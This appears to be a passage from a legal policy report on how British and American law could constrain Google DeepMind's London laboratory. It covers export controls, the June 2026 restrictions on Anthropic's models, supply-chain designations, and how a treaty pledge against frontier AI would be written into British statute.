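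On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law from 1952, against the chipmaker Nexperia. He feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. For up to a year, Nexperia could not relocate assets, intellectual property or operations without the minister's permission, and he could block or reverse its decisions. In separate proceedings, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed control of the shares with an independent administrator. British ministers have no power over DeepMind equivalent to the Dutch minister's, because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies only to acquisitions.

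China retaliated on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese operations to export certain products. Nexperia sent roughly 70% of the chips it made in Europe to China for packaging and testing, so car factories began to run short, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi at the end of October, China began allowing exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order.

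Suspending the Dutch order did not reunite the company. Nexperia's Chinese arm had told its staff to ignore instructions from Nijmegen, and the European side had stopped sending it silicon wafers, saying the Chinese arm had not paid. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation of the company's management and kept Zhang suspended. The Dutch had kept their influence over the headquarters and the European plants, but they could not enforce their decisions at the plant in China.

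### Why a laboratory is harder to hold

British officials could keep the furnaces at Scunthorpe running because nearly everything they needed was already there or for sale. The furnaces could not be moved, the workers lived nearby and wanted the plant to stay open, and many foreign suppliers would sell Britain coal. Jingye, the plant's Chinese owner, could refuse to cooperate, but it could not shut the plant down from China.

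If ministers took over DeepMind Technologies Limited under a law like the Steel Act, they would control a contractor with almost no equipment and no customers outside Alphabet. Google could stop paying it and could cut off the researchers' access to Google's chips and model weights in minutes. Officials could try to buy compute elsewhere, but they would be starting without Gemini and with only the researchers who chose to stay.

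Nexperia is the closer comparison because it also had parts in several countries, but the Dutch government was in a stronger position than Britain would be. The Nijmegen company was the parent of the Chinese operations, so a Dutch order to it went to the top of the business. A British order to DeepMind Technologies Limited would go to a subsidiary with no authority over Google LLC or its data centres. Nexperia's European chip plants were also useful without the plant in China, since the company could look for packaging elsewhere, though that would take time. A London research group without Google's compute could still do research, but it could not train a Gemini model.

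A government that wanted to end frontier work in London would have an easier task than the British and Dutch ministers, who were trying to keep production going. It would not need Google's chips, money or cooperation. Ministers could forbid the work, and most employees would obey a law that threatened them with prison. Inspectors would still have trouble telling forbidden work from permitted research, because from the outside an engineer in London adjusting a training run in Iowa looks much like one studying proteins. They would need Google's records of what its London staff do on machines abroad.

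## What American law can compel, including from staff in London

American officials could cut the London staff off from Gemini by writing to Google LLC in California. The US Commerce Department did much the same to Anthropic in June 2026, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. The department relied on export control law, which governs what leaves the country and which foreigners may see it. That law works well against an American company's foreign office but badly against its American staff, because a citizen in California who trains a model on chips in Iowa is not exporting anything.

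### Exports, deemed exports and private letters

The Export Control Reform Act 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They apply to goods, software and "technology", which means much the same as in British export law.

The definition of an export, which Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* reprints, includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. If Google shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer who works in Mountain View on a visa, it has exported the design to India under this rule. A similar rule applies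 abroad, so showing the design to a French engineer in London can count as sending it on from Britain to France.

A foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. According to CustomsMobile, the Act's definition also covers companies not incorporated in the United States. DeepMind Technologies Limited is an English company, so it is very probably a foreign person even though Alphabet owns it.

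These definitions rarely affect DeepMind's London staff, since most technology can go to Britain without a licence. But BIS can immediately require a particular company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an is-informed letter. BIS does not have to publish the letter or consult anyone first. It has sent them fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often ahead of public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Wilfully ignoring a licence requirement is a crime, with a sentence of up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

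The Act also lets the department restrict what Americans do abroad, even with foreign technology, but only for a few purposes such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. In October 2022 BIS used this power to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China, and some employers took their American engineers off the work within days. Americans in Google's London office could in theory receive a similar order, but none of the permitted purposes clearly fits an American-owned laboratory.

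### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was public and had safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a limited group of organisations. Key pointed out in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Fable had been available for only a few days.

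At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

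The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not tell at short notice which users were foreign. Its older models stayed on. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States.

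The two sides disagreed about whether this was justified. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a further motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

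Downing Street, then under Sir Keir Starmer, spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt British users from the Anthropic ban, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An unnamed source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of this. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials thought any relaxation would more likely apply worldwide. The evidence for the refusal comes from anonymous sources, but it is consistent with the two later relaxations, neither of which singled out Britain.

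Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained subject to the controls.

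On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane reports that in return Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on standards for future releases. Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick's department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies away from the most powerful models.

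Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case in July after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

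No public evidence shows that any other developer has received such an order. In the nearest case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners on 26 June because the government had asked it to. BIS keeps its letters private, so another developer could have received one without the public knowing, but a letter that forced a developer to withdraw a popular product would be hard to hide.

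Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore separate a laboratory from its foreign staff in an evening, without a vote in Congress or a hearing.

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a section of the regulations that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown could find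 no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

More basically, a customer who uses a model over the internet may not receive an export at all. The customer gets only answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

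Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same objection from the wording of the deemed-export rule. The rule requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The government could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. But people can also, with effort, work out a program's design from its object code, the version a computer runs, and the regulations exempt object code from the deemed-export rule. The objection seems stronger than the government's answer when the users are ordinary customers.

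The letter's drafting added to the confusion. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, who thought the letter was so badly written that it might not restrict chatbot use at all.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument for the government. If a model writes working code for a cyber attack, that answer may itself be controlled technology, and giving it to a foreigner may be an export. This would justify blocking some answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the company's filters could not be trusted, which was the point in dispute.

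An employee who can open or copy a model's weights has received the technology in a way that a customer has not, because the weights are the model. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both regard the weights as the best fit for export control. Some doubt remains even about the weights because, as Mayer Brown notes, the letter did not identify the controlled item that the models were supposedly needed to develop, produce or use. But a researcher at King's Cross who works on Gemini's weights would have a much weaker case for being outside the controls than a customer in Leeds who uses the chatbot.

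A company that challenged an order in court would also face a slow process and unfavorable law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the general statute that lets American courts review government agencies, so a challenger would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it, and had its models back before any judge could have ruled.

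### The same letter, addressed to Google

Everything in this section is inference. No American official is known to have threatened Google with such an order, and one looks unlikely while Google is on good terms with the administration. But the legal mechanism would be the same if Lutnick's letter of 12 June had gone to Google LLC and named the newest Gemini models, including those still in training.

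Nearly everyone in the London office would lose access. The British and other foreign staff are foreign persons wherever they work. American citizens are not, but the letter also covered "any destination worldwide", so Google would probably need a licence to give even them access in London. An American employee could continue working with the model by travelling to California, but a British colleague could not. Hassabis would also lose access, as would AISI, whose testers work for a foreign government.

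The order would also apply inside the United States. Any of Gemini's leaders in California who are neither citizens nor permanent residents would lose access to the models they oversee. Rozenshtein made the same point about Anthropic, where the order risked excluding some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

How much work stopped would depend on which of Rozenshtein's readings of the control the department adopted.

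| What the order controls | What a London researcher would lose | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Opening, copying or changing them, and probably most work on training and on how the network functions inside | Asking the model questions, as a customer does |
| Dangerous answers | The model's help with subjects such as hacking | Most work on Gemini, if Google's filters are good enough |
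| Any access | All use of the model, including through other software | Work on older models, and research that needs no controlled technology |

Anthropic understood its order to cover any access. Read that way, a similar order covering Gemini would disrupt work well beyond the Gemini teams. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such an order can apply to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a controlled model, and to foreign affiliates that use them. For example, a London scientist who studies proteins but writes code with the newest Gemini would have to switch to an older model.

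Gemini's training would continue, because American citizens and permanent residents in California could run it without their London colleagues. The London researchers could keep sending ideas, since information that enters the United States is not an export. But the California staff could not send back results that revealed controlled technology. Without those results, the London researchers would not learn whether their proposed changes to the model had worked, and they would soon have little to contribute.

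Google would have a harder decision about its customers than Anthropic had. It is unlikely to know the nationality of everyone who uses the Gemini app, so, like Anthropic, it might have to withdraw the named models from all of them. It could fall back on older models, but Gemini is part of Google's search engine and office software, so the disruption would be far greater than it was for Anthropic. For that reason, officials might prefer a letter that covered only unreleased models or only staff. Companies may also get better at sorting their users by nationality. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality.

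Copies of the weights already in British data centres would stay there. But the June letter also covered transfers within a foreign country, so on a broad reading Google would need a licence before letting anyone in Britain use those copies.

A licence, or an exemption like the one of 26 June, could restore the London staff's access. Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks to get theirs back. The department might refuse, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on military intelligence, in a 2024 copy, set a presumption of denial for licence applications. Lutnick's second letter shows that the Secretary can set that presumption aside.

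Lutnick exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees", but many of the people in London may be employed by other Alphabet companies. Google's lawyers would have to get each of those employers named in any similar exemption, along with DeepMind Technologies Limited.

A licence can also carry conditions. The department could let the London laboratory test models for safety but not train them, require its staff to work on machines in the United States without copying anything, or set an expiry date. The department would then have continuing influence over the British laboratory's work, and Google LLC would have to enforce the terms. The British government would have no role unless the Americans invited it, though it might try to respond with its own orders.

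### British for technology, American for chips

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats the English company quite differently. It covers advanced chips and Chinese companies that avoid American controls by renting chips in other countries. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order requires.

The rule classifies companies partly by where their ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS has applied this test to advanced chips since 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). It now also applies the test to the customers of data centres, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a large amount of compute to a company covered by the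 test. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster for frontier AI.

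The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is high. It makes an exception for companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports.

DeepMind Technologies Limited has a British holding company directly above it, but its ultimate parent is Alphabet, in California, so it counts as American under this rule. The restriction on Chinese customers does not apply to it, and Britain is not one of the five countries. If Google equipped a data centre in Singapore for its London researchers, the exception for American parents should cover the chips, whereas an independent British laboratory would need a licence for the same chips in the same building. DeepMind would probably need one today if its founders had won full independence from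 Google.

So American law treats the same English company as foreign when it receives technology and as American when it uses chips, because the two rules have different purposes. The deemed-export rule concerns who gains technical knowledge, and a British researcher gains it regardless of who owns the laboratory. The chip rule concerns who controls and benefits from the computing, which BIS assumes is the parent company.

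The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five. If he added Britain, Google's data centres there would presumably still qualify for the exception, while a British-owned competitor would need licences. This makes the chip rule a weak tool against Google DeepMind in particular. An American government that wanted to deny the laboratory compute would do better to go to Alphabet, which owns the chips.

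The November rule on remote access to chips also bears on the argument about remote use. In it, BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips and to changes in their use, rather than declaring every remote session an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the agency's old position without fully overturning it. That conclusion slightly weakens the case for the June order, which assumed that the old position no longer applied.

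The same rule formally removed model weights from the list of controlled items. The Biden administration had added the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule, and had extended the control to certain weights produced abroad, but BIS never enforced it. No published American rule therefore now requires a licence to send Gemini's weights to London. BIS could still impose the requirement through an is-informed letter, which can cover items that are not on the list.

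### Other powers over Google

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work and direct how they allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. A president could in principle claim time on Google's chips, which would slow a training run. But Congress wrote the Act to get things made, so it would be a weak legal basis for a ban. It has been more useful for obtaining information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on it to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it.

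The Pentagon has used a different power against Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says that they told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work.

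Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. The judge in California first blocked the measures provisionally. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported that a government lawyer had told her Anthropic might alter its software so that it did not work as the military expected. In August she ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech, and called the government's evidence slim. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

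The appeals court's reasoning could apply to Google. The majority accepted that a developer's ability to influence its own models is a security risk, and Google has the same ability over Gemini. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, wrote to the court in support of Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Google has since agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, so it does not have the disagreement with the government that Anthropic had. A designation would lose Google customers, but it would not forbid the company to train a model or to employ anyone in London.

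Federal review of frontier models is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it, so officials can check it for cyber security and national security risks. The order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement. Officials had until August to write a classified test for deciding which models the order covers. No public record since then shows that the review has become compulsory.

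HSF Kramer doubts that it is voluntary in practice, because a developer that refuses may expect an export order. The timing partly supports this, since Anthropic received its letter ten days after the executive order. But Anthropic had worked with the American government on testing Fable before the launch, so cooperation did not protect it. Spencer Fane's lawyers also point out that the letter lifting the controls set no criteria for reimposing them and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

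If the White House asked Google to stop training Gemini, Google could lawfully refuse, because neither the executive order nor export law would oblige its American staff to stop. But Google would have to consider that the Commerce Department could act against its foreign staff and customers the same day.

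## Whether a British pledge to forgo frontier AI would bind the laboratory

A British pledge to forgo frontier AI would not bind Google DeepMind until Parliament turned it into law. When ministers signed the pledge, only the British state would take on a duty, owed to other states, to stop the work. The extent of Google's duties would depend on how Parliament worded the law. The most likely wordings would end frontier work in London but allow Gemini's training in the United States to continue.

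### From signature to statute

British courts treat a treaty as an agreement between governments and do not enforce it unless Parliament has incorporated it into domestic law. The UK Supreme Court restated this rule in *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021), a case about a welfare payment limited to two children per family. The families relied partly on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Britain has ratified but not incorporated. The court held that "an unincorporated treaty does not form part of the law of the United Kingdom", and that it was not for judges to decide whether the government had broken one. For the same reason, a campaign group that sued Google for breaching a restraint agreement would lose if Parliament had not incorporated the agreement.

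Ministers could not bind the laboratory to the pledge on their own authority. They make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without an Act of Parliament, but English judges have held since 1610 that the Crown cannot use those powers to create a new offence.

Before Britain ratifies a treaty, ministers must normally lay the text before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. If the Commons votes against ratification, ministers must give their reasons for proceeding and wait another 21 sitting days, and the Commons can repeat this indefinitely. The Lords can only require ministers to give their reasons. The Commons has never used its power, according to the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*. The Lords have voted against one treaty, the Rwanda asylum agreement of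 2024, which delayed ratification by about three months. A government with a majority could therefore expect to ratify a restraint agreement. But the explanatory notes to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, which set up this procedure, confirm that a treaty still needs an Act of Parliament to take effect in domestic law.

The Foreign Office usually wants that Act in place before it ratifies, so that Britain does not breach the treaty as soon as it is bound. This can take years. Britain signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but Parliament did not pass the necessary Act until April 1996, and the government ratified a month later. Parliament could move much faster, as it did over British Steel, but Google would still know from the signature, and probably from the negotiations, that a ban was coming.

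If Burnham got his G20 deal, it might be a declaration or a memorandum of understanding rather than a treaty. The government would then not have to notify Parliament, and the commitment would be political rather than legal. A public promise can sometimes bind a state without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Even such a promise would bind only the British state, and Google could lawfully ignore it.

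If Britain ratified a treaty and Parliament then failed to legislate for it, other states could still hold Britain responsible, because under international law a state cannot use a gap in its domestic law as an excuse. Under MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Britain would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The governing council could then call for sanctions or require Britain to give up AI hardware. Ministers would have a strong reason to legislate, since Britain would be penalised for work that Google was doing.

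### The Chemical Weapons Act as a model

The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* is a good British model for the legislation, because Parliament passed it to carry out a treaty under which states gave up a whole class of weapons. It forbids anyone to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon, or to make military preparations to use one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The ban covers everyone in Britain, including foreign visitors and companies. Abroad, it covers only British nationals, companies and other bodies incorporated in Britain or Northern Ireland, and Scottish partnerships. A British court could try a British chemist for making nerve agent in Iowa, but not an American colleague at the same bench. The convention required Britain to cover its nationals abroad, and Parliament added British companies. The ban in the *Biological Weapons Act 1974* now likewise applies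 abroad only to acts by "a United Kingdom person".

Parliament also let ministers extend the chemical weapons ban to companies registered in the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man or a colony, and they did so for Jersey in the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998*. An AI statute would need a similar power, because Alphabet can set up a new company offshore more easily than anyone can build a chemical plant.

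The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* binds the government too. Nobody can prosecute the Crown under it, but the High Court can declare the Crown's conduct unlawful, and individual officials are as liable as anyone else. An AI statute would need the same rule, because a pledge to forgo frontier AI covers the state's own work, such as a defence laboratory training a large model.

The Chemical Weapons Act's test of purpose would not transfer well to AI. Under the Act, an object is not a chemical weapon if its maker intends it only for permitted purposes, so a toxic chemical made for an ordinary factory is legal. Google builds Gemini for ordinary customers and would pass any such test. But a restraint agreement restricts models because of what they might be able to do, whatever their makers intend. MIRI's draft therefore relies on size, and states are to assume that a developer that exceeds the agreement's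 limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

The 1996 Act also left a gap for Britons who helped foreigners make chemical weapons abroad. English law generally punishes a helper only if the person helped has committed an offence. The Act does not cover an American who makes a chemical weapon in America, so a Briton who only advised that person might have escaped punishment. Parliament therefore made it a crime, in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, to help a foreigner do abroad what would be an offence for a Briton. An AI statute would be nearly useless against Google DeepMind without a similar clause, because the London staff mostly help with training that an American company carries out in America.

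### Four ways to write the ban

Parliament would find few foreign laws on which to model a ban on frontier development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 90 prohibitions on particular uses of general-purpose AI, 24 on capabilities, which such a ban would most resemble, and 13 on outcomes. Only a few of the jurisdictions had rules on the gravest risks, such as loss of control.

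The simplest ban would cover acts in Britain. It would apply to everyone in the London office, whatever their nationality and whichever Alphabet company employs them, and British police could enforce it. Its reach would depend on how the offence was worded. An engineer at King's Cross who wrote code for a training run in Iowa might be innocent if the offence was to "conduct a training run", but would be guilty if it was to develop a frontier model or help someone else develop one. English courts will also generally try an offence if a substantial part of it took place in England, so prosecutors might argue that a training run planned and partly steered from London was an English offence even if the chips were in Iowa. The ban would not cover work that Google did abroad without help from London.

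A ban on companies incorporated in Britain would also apply to their work overseas. If DeepMind Technologies Limited rented chips in Norway and trained a frontier model there, it would break British law. But the ban would not cover Google LLC, the company with which DSIT signed its memorandum on access to Gemini. On its own, this ban would also be easy to avoid. The English company has no employees, so Alphabet could cancel its research contracts and have Google LLC employ the London researchers directly.

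Parliament could close that loophole by copying the part of the Bribery Act that covers foreign companies, rather than the part that covers British citizens. A foreign company that does some of its business in Britain commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe anywhere in the world and it had no adequate procedures to prevent this. Google LLC provides Google's services to British users, so similar wording in an AI statute would very probably cover it and make the training run in Iowa an offence in British law. This would be the most ambitious version of a company ban, and the most likely to start a quarrel with Washington.

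A ban on frontier AI work by British nationals would apply wherever they worked. Hassabis could not avoid it by moving to California, nor could a British engineer who already lived there. But it would not cover foreign staff, even in London, so a French engineer at King's Cross could carry on with work that a British colleague had to stop. Google would know the nationality of most of the staff affected, because British employers have to check people's right to work before hiring them.

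Enforcing a nationality ban abroad would be much harder than identifying the people it covered. Britain cannot arrest anyone in California, and its extradition treaty with the United States applies only to conduct that is a crime in both countries. If frontier AI remained legal in America, a British engineer in Mountain View would be safe from arrest until they next visited Britain. Some people would accept that risk, but it is a serious one for anyone with parents or children in Britain.

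A ban on selling the resulting models in Britain would not restrict their training, but it would keep them off the British market. It would apply equally to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, regardless of where they were based or who worked for them. The ban would also have to cover models offered for free, since many people use the Gemini app without paying.

The sales ban would also have to deal with distillation, which Google has used to make some of its Flash models. Google could train a very large model in Iowa, distil it into a small one, and offer only the small one in Britain. The small model's own training run might be below the threshold, and officials would need Google's records to find out. Google could also respond by keeping its new models out of Britain, in which case it would lose British revenue and British users would go without them.

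### One training run under each ban

Suppose that Google LLC trains a new Gemini model in Iowa with 10²⁶ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, and the total is the usual measure of the compute used to train a model. This run would use 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Managers in Mountain View direct it. Researchers at King's Cross devised part of the training method and wrote some of the code, and a few of them follow the run from there and suggest changes. Only some of the London group are British, and several Britons work on the run in California. Google plans to offer the model in Britain. This division of labour is a plausible guess at how Google works now.

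The table assumes that Parliament bans both training a frontier model and helping to develop one, and that the United States allows the training run.

| The ban covers | Who would break it | Who would not | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in Britain | Everyone in London who works on the model, of any nationality, and any company that does the work there | Staff in California, including Britons | It continues without London |
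| Companies incorporated in Britain | DeepMind Technologies Limited, if it supplies research for the model, and any other British company in the group that does so | Google LLC, Alphabet and individual staff | It continues, perhaps with the same London staff on new contracts |
| British nationals anywhere | Britons in London and in California | Foreign staff in either place, and every company | It continues with fewer people |
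| Selling the model in Britain | Google LLC or any other company that offers it there | Everyone who built it | It continues, and the model is for sale elsewhere |

Google could finish the run even under all of these bans together. A statute modelled on the Chemical Weapons Act would combine the ban on acts in Britain with the bans on British companies and nationals. Google would then lose its London staff and any Britons in California who chose to obey. Adding the sales ban would put some financial pressure on Google LLC, the only company in the example that could cancel the run.

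How much the ban would hurt Google depends partly on timing. If the London researchers had already delivered their code when the ban took effect, Google LLC could keep using it. Parliament could not punish the researchers for that earlier work, because the European Convention on Human Rights forbids retrospective criminal laws. If a problem arose halfway through the training run and only the London researchers understood the relevant code, losing them might delay Google by weeks. Google has not published enough about London's share of the work on Gemini for outsiders to say which case is more likely.

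An engineer who improves training software may not know whether a colleague in California will use it for a small experiment or for a run above the threshold, whereas a chemist generally knows when the product is nerve agent. Parliament would have to decide whether an honest mistake was a defence. If it was, Google might be tempted to tell its London staff as little as possible.

### What the published drafts would require

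MIRI's draft of November 2025 gives some idea of what a British statute would have to carry out. A state that joined would have to apply these limits to training:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer discloses its code and data in advance and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
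| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions the agreement's officials approve, for example in medicine |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lowest of these limits and two years to reach 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, which is fifty times the 10²⁴ ceiling. Google could keep running its existing Gemini models, but it could not train a successor on anything like the present scale or improve an old model very much.

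In London, though, the draft's limits on research would probably matter more than its limits on training, because London has many researchers and few chips. The draft restricts work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training across sites that inspectors do not monitor. DiLoCo, a technique that Google DeepMind researchers published for training on separate groups of chips, seems to fall under the last restriction. The draft permits and encourages research for particular applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, so much of the laboratory's scientific work could continue.

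Some projects would be hard to classify because they serve both scientific research and the development of general-purpose models. Fortune (2025) reported that British scientists were to get priority access to tools including AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a calculation in Gemini's training, cutting total training time by about 1%. Under MIRI's draft, an international office would decide whether such research was banned or could continue under monitoring.

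Inspectors could also visit the laboratory, interview researchers, track their later jobs, and place American and Chinese auditors inside organisations that used to do frontier research. Google DeepMind's London office would be an obvious candidate. Parliament would have to give these auditors a legal right to be there, and that may be harder to pass than the ban itself.

A British statute would also have to keep up with changes that Britain did not control. The draft's governing council starts with only the United States and China, which can amend the agreement by consensus, and the head of its technical body can change a threshold immediately for 30 days. If Parliament wrote 10²⁴ into an Act, the figure could quickly become outdated, so the Act would have to let ministers change it by order. Britain would have had more influence under an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty,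 with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, which gave the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Britain, seats on a 15-member council that decided most matters by majority.

The training and research articles in the November draft both use the phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction", and neither mentions subsidiaries, foreign owners or nationals abroad. In the Iowa example, Britain could argue that it had kept to the training article, because an American company carried out the run on American soil. It could not make that argument under the research article if officials had classed the London work as banned, because people in London would have done that work.

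The draft's commentary discusses a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Under it, each state must stop the part that happens under its authority. Google DeepMind is close to this case, with the company and the chips in the United States and some of the staff in Britain. This approach avoids having to decide which country a laboratory belongs to, and it works well while every state has the same duties. If the United States had an exemption, no state would have to stop the work done in Iowa, although Britain would still have to stop the work done in London.

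MIRI has also described the draft more broadly than its wording supports. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI said the duty not to assist banned research travels "with people and organizations", so that a researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement would still risk arrest. The article places that duty on states. A government could reasonably read it as requiring them to police their own territory and stop funding such work abroad, but not to prosecute citizens who emigrate. Negotiators who wanted the wider rule could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which expressly requires each state to apply its criminal law to its nationals anywhere.

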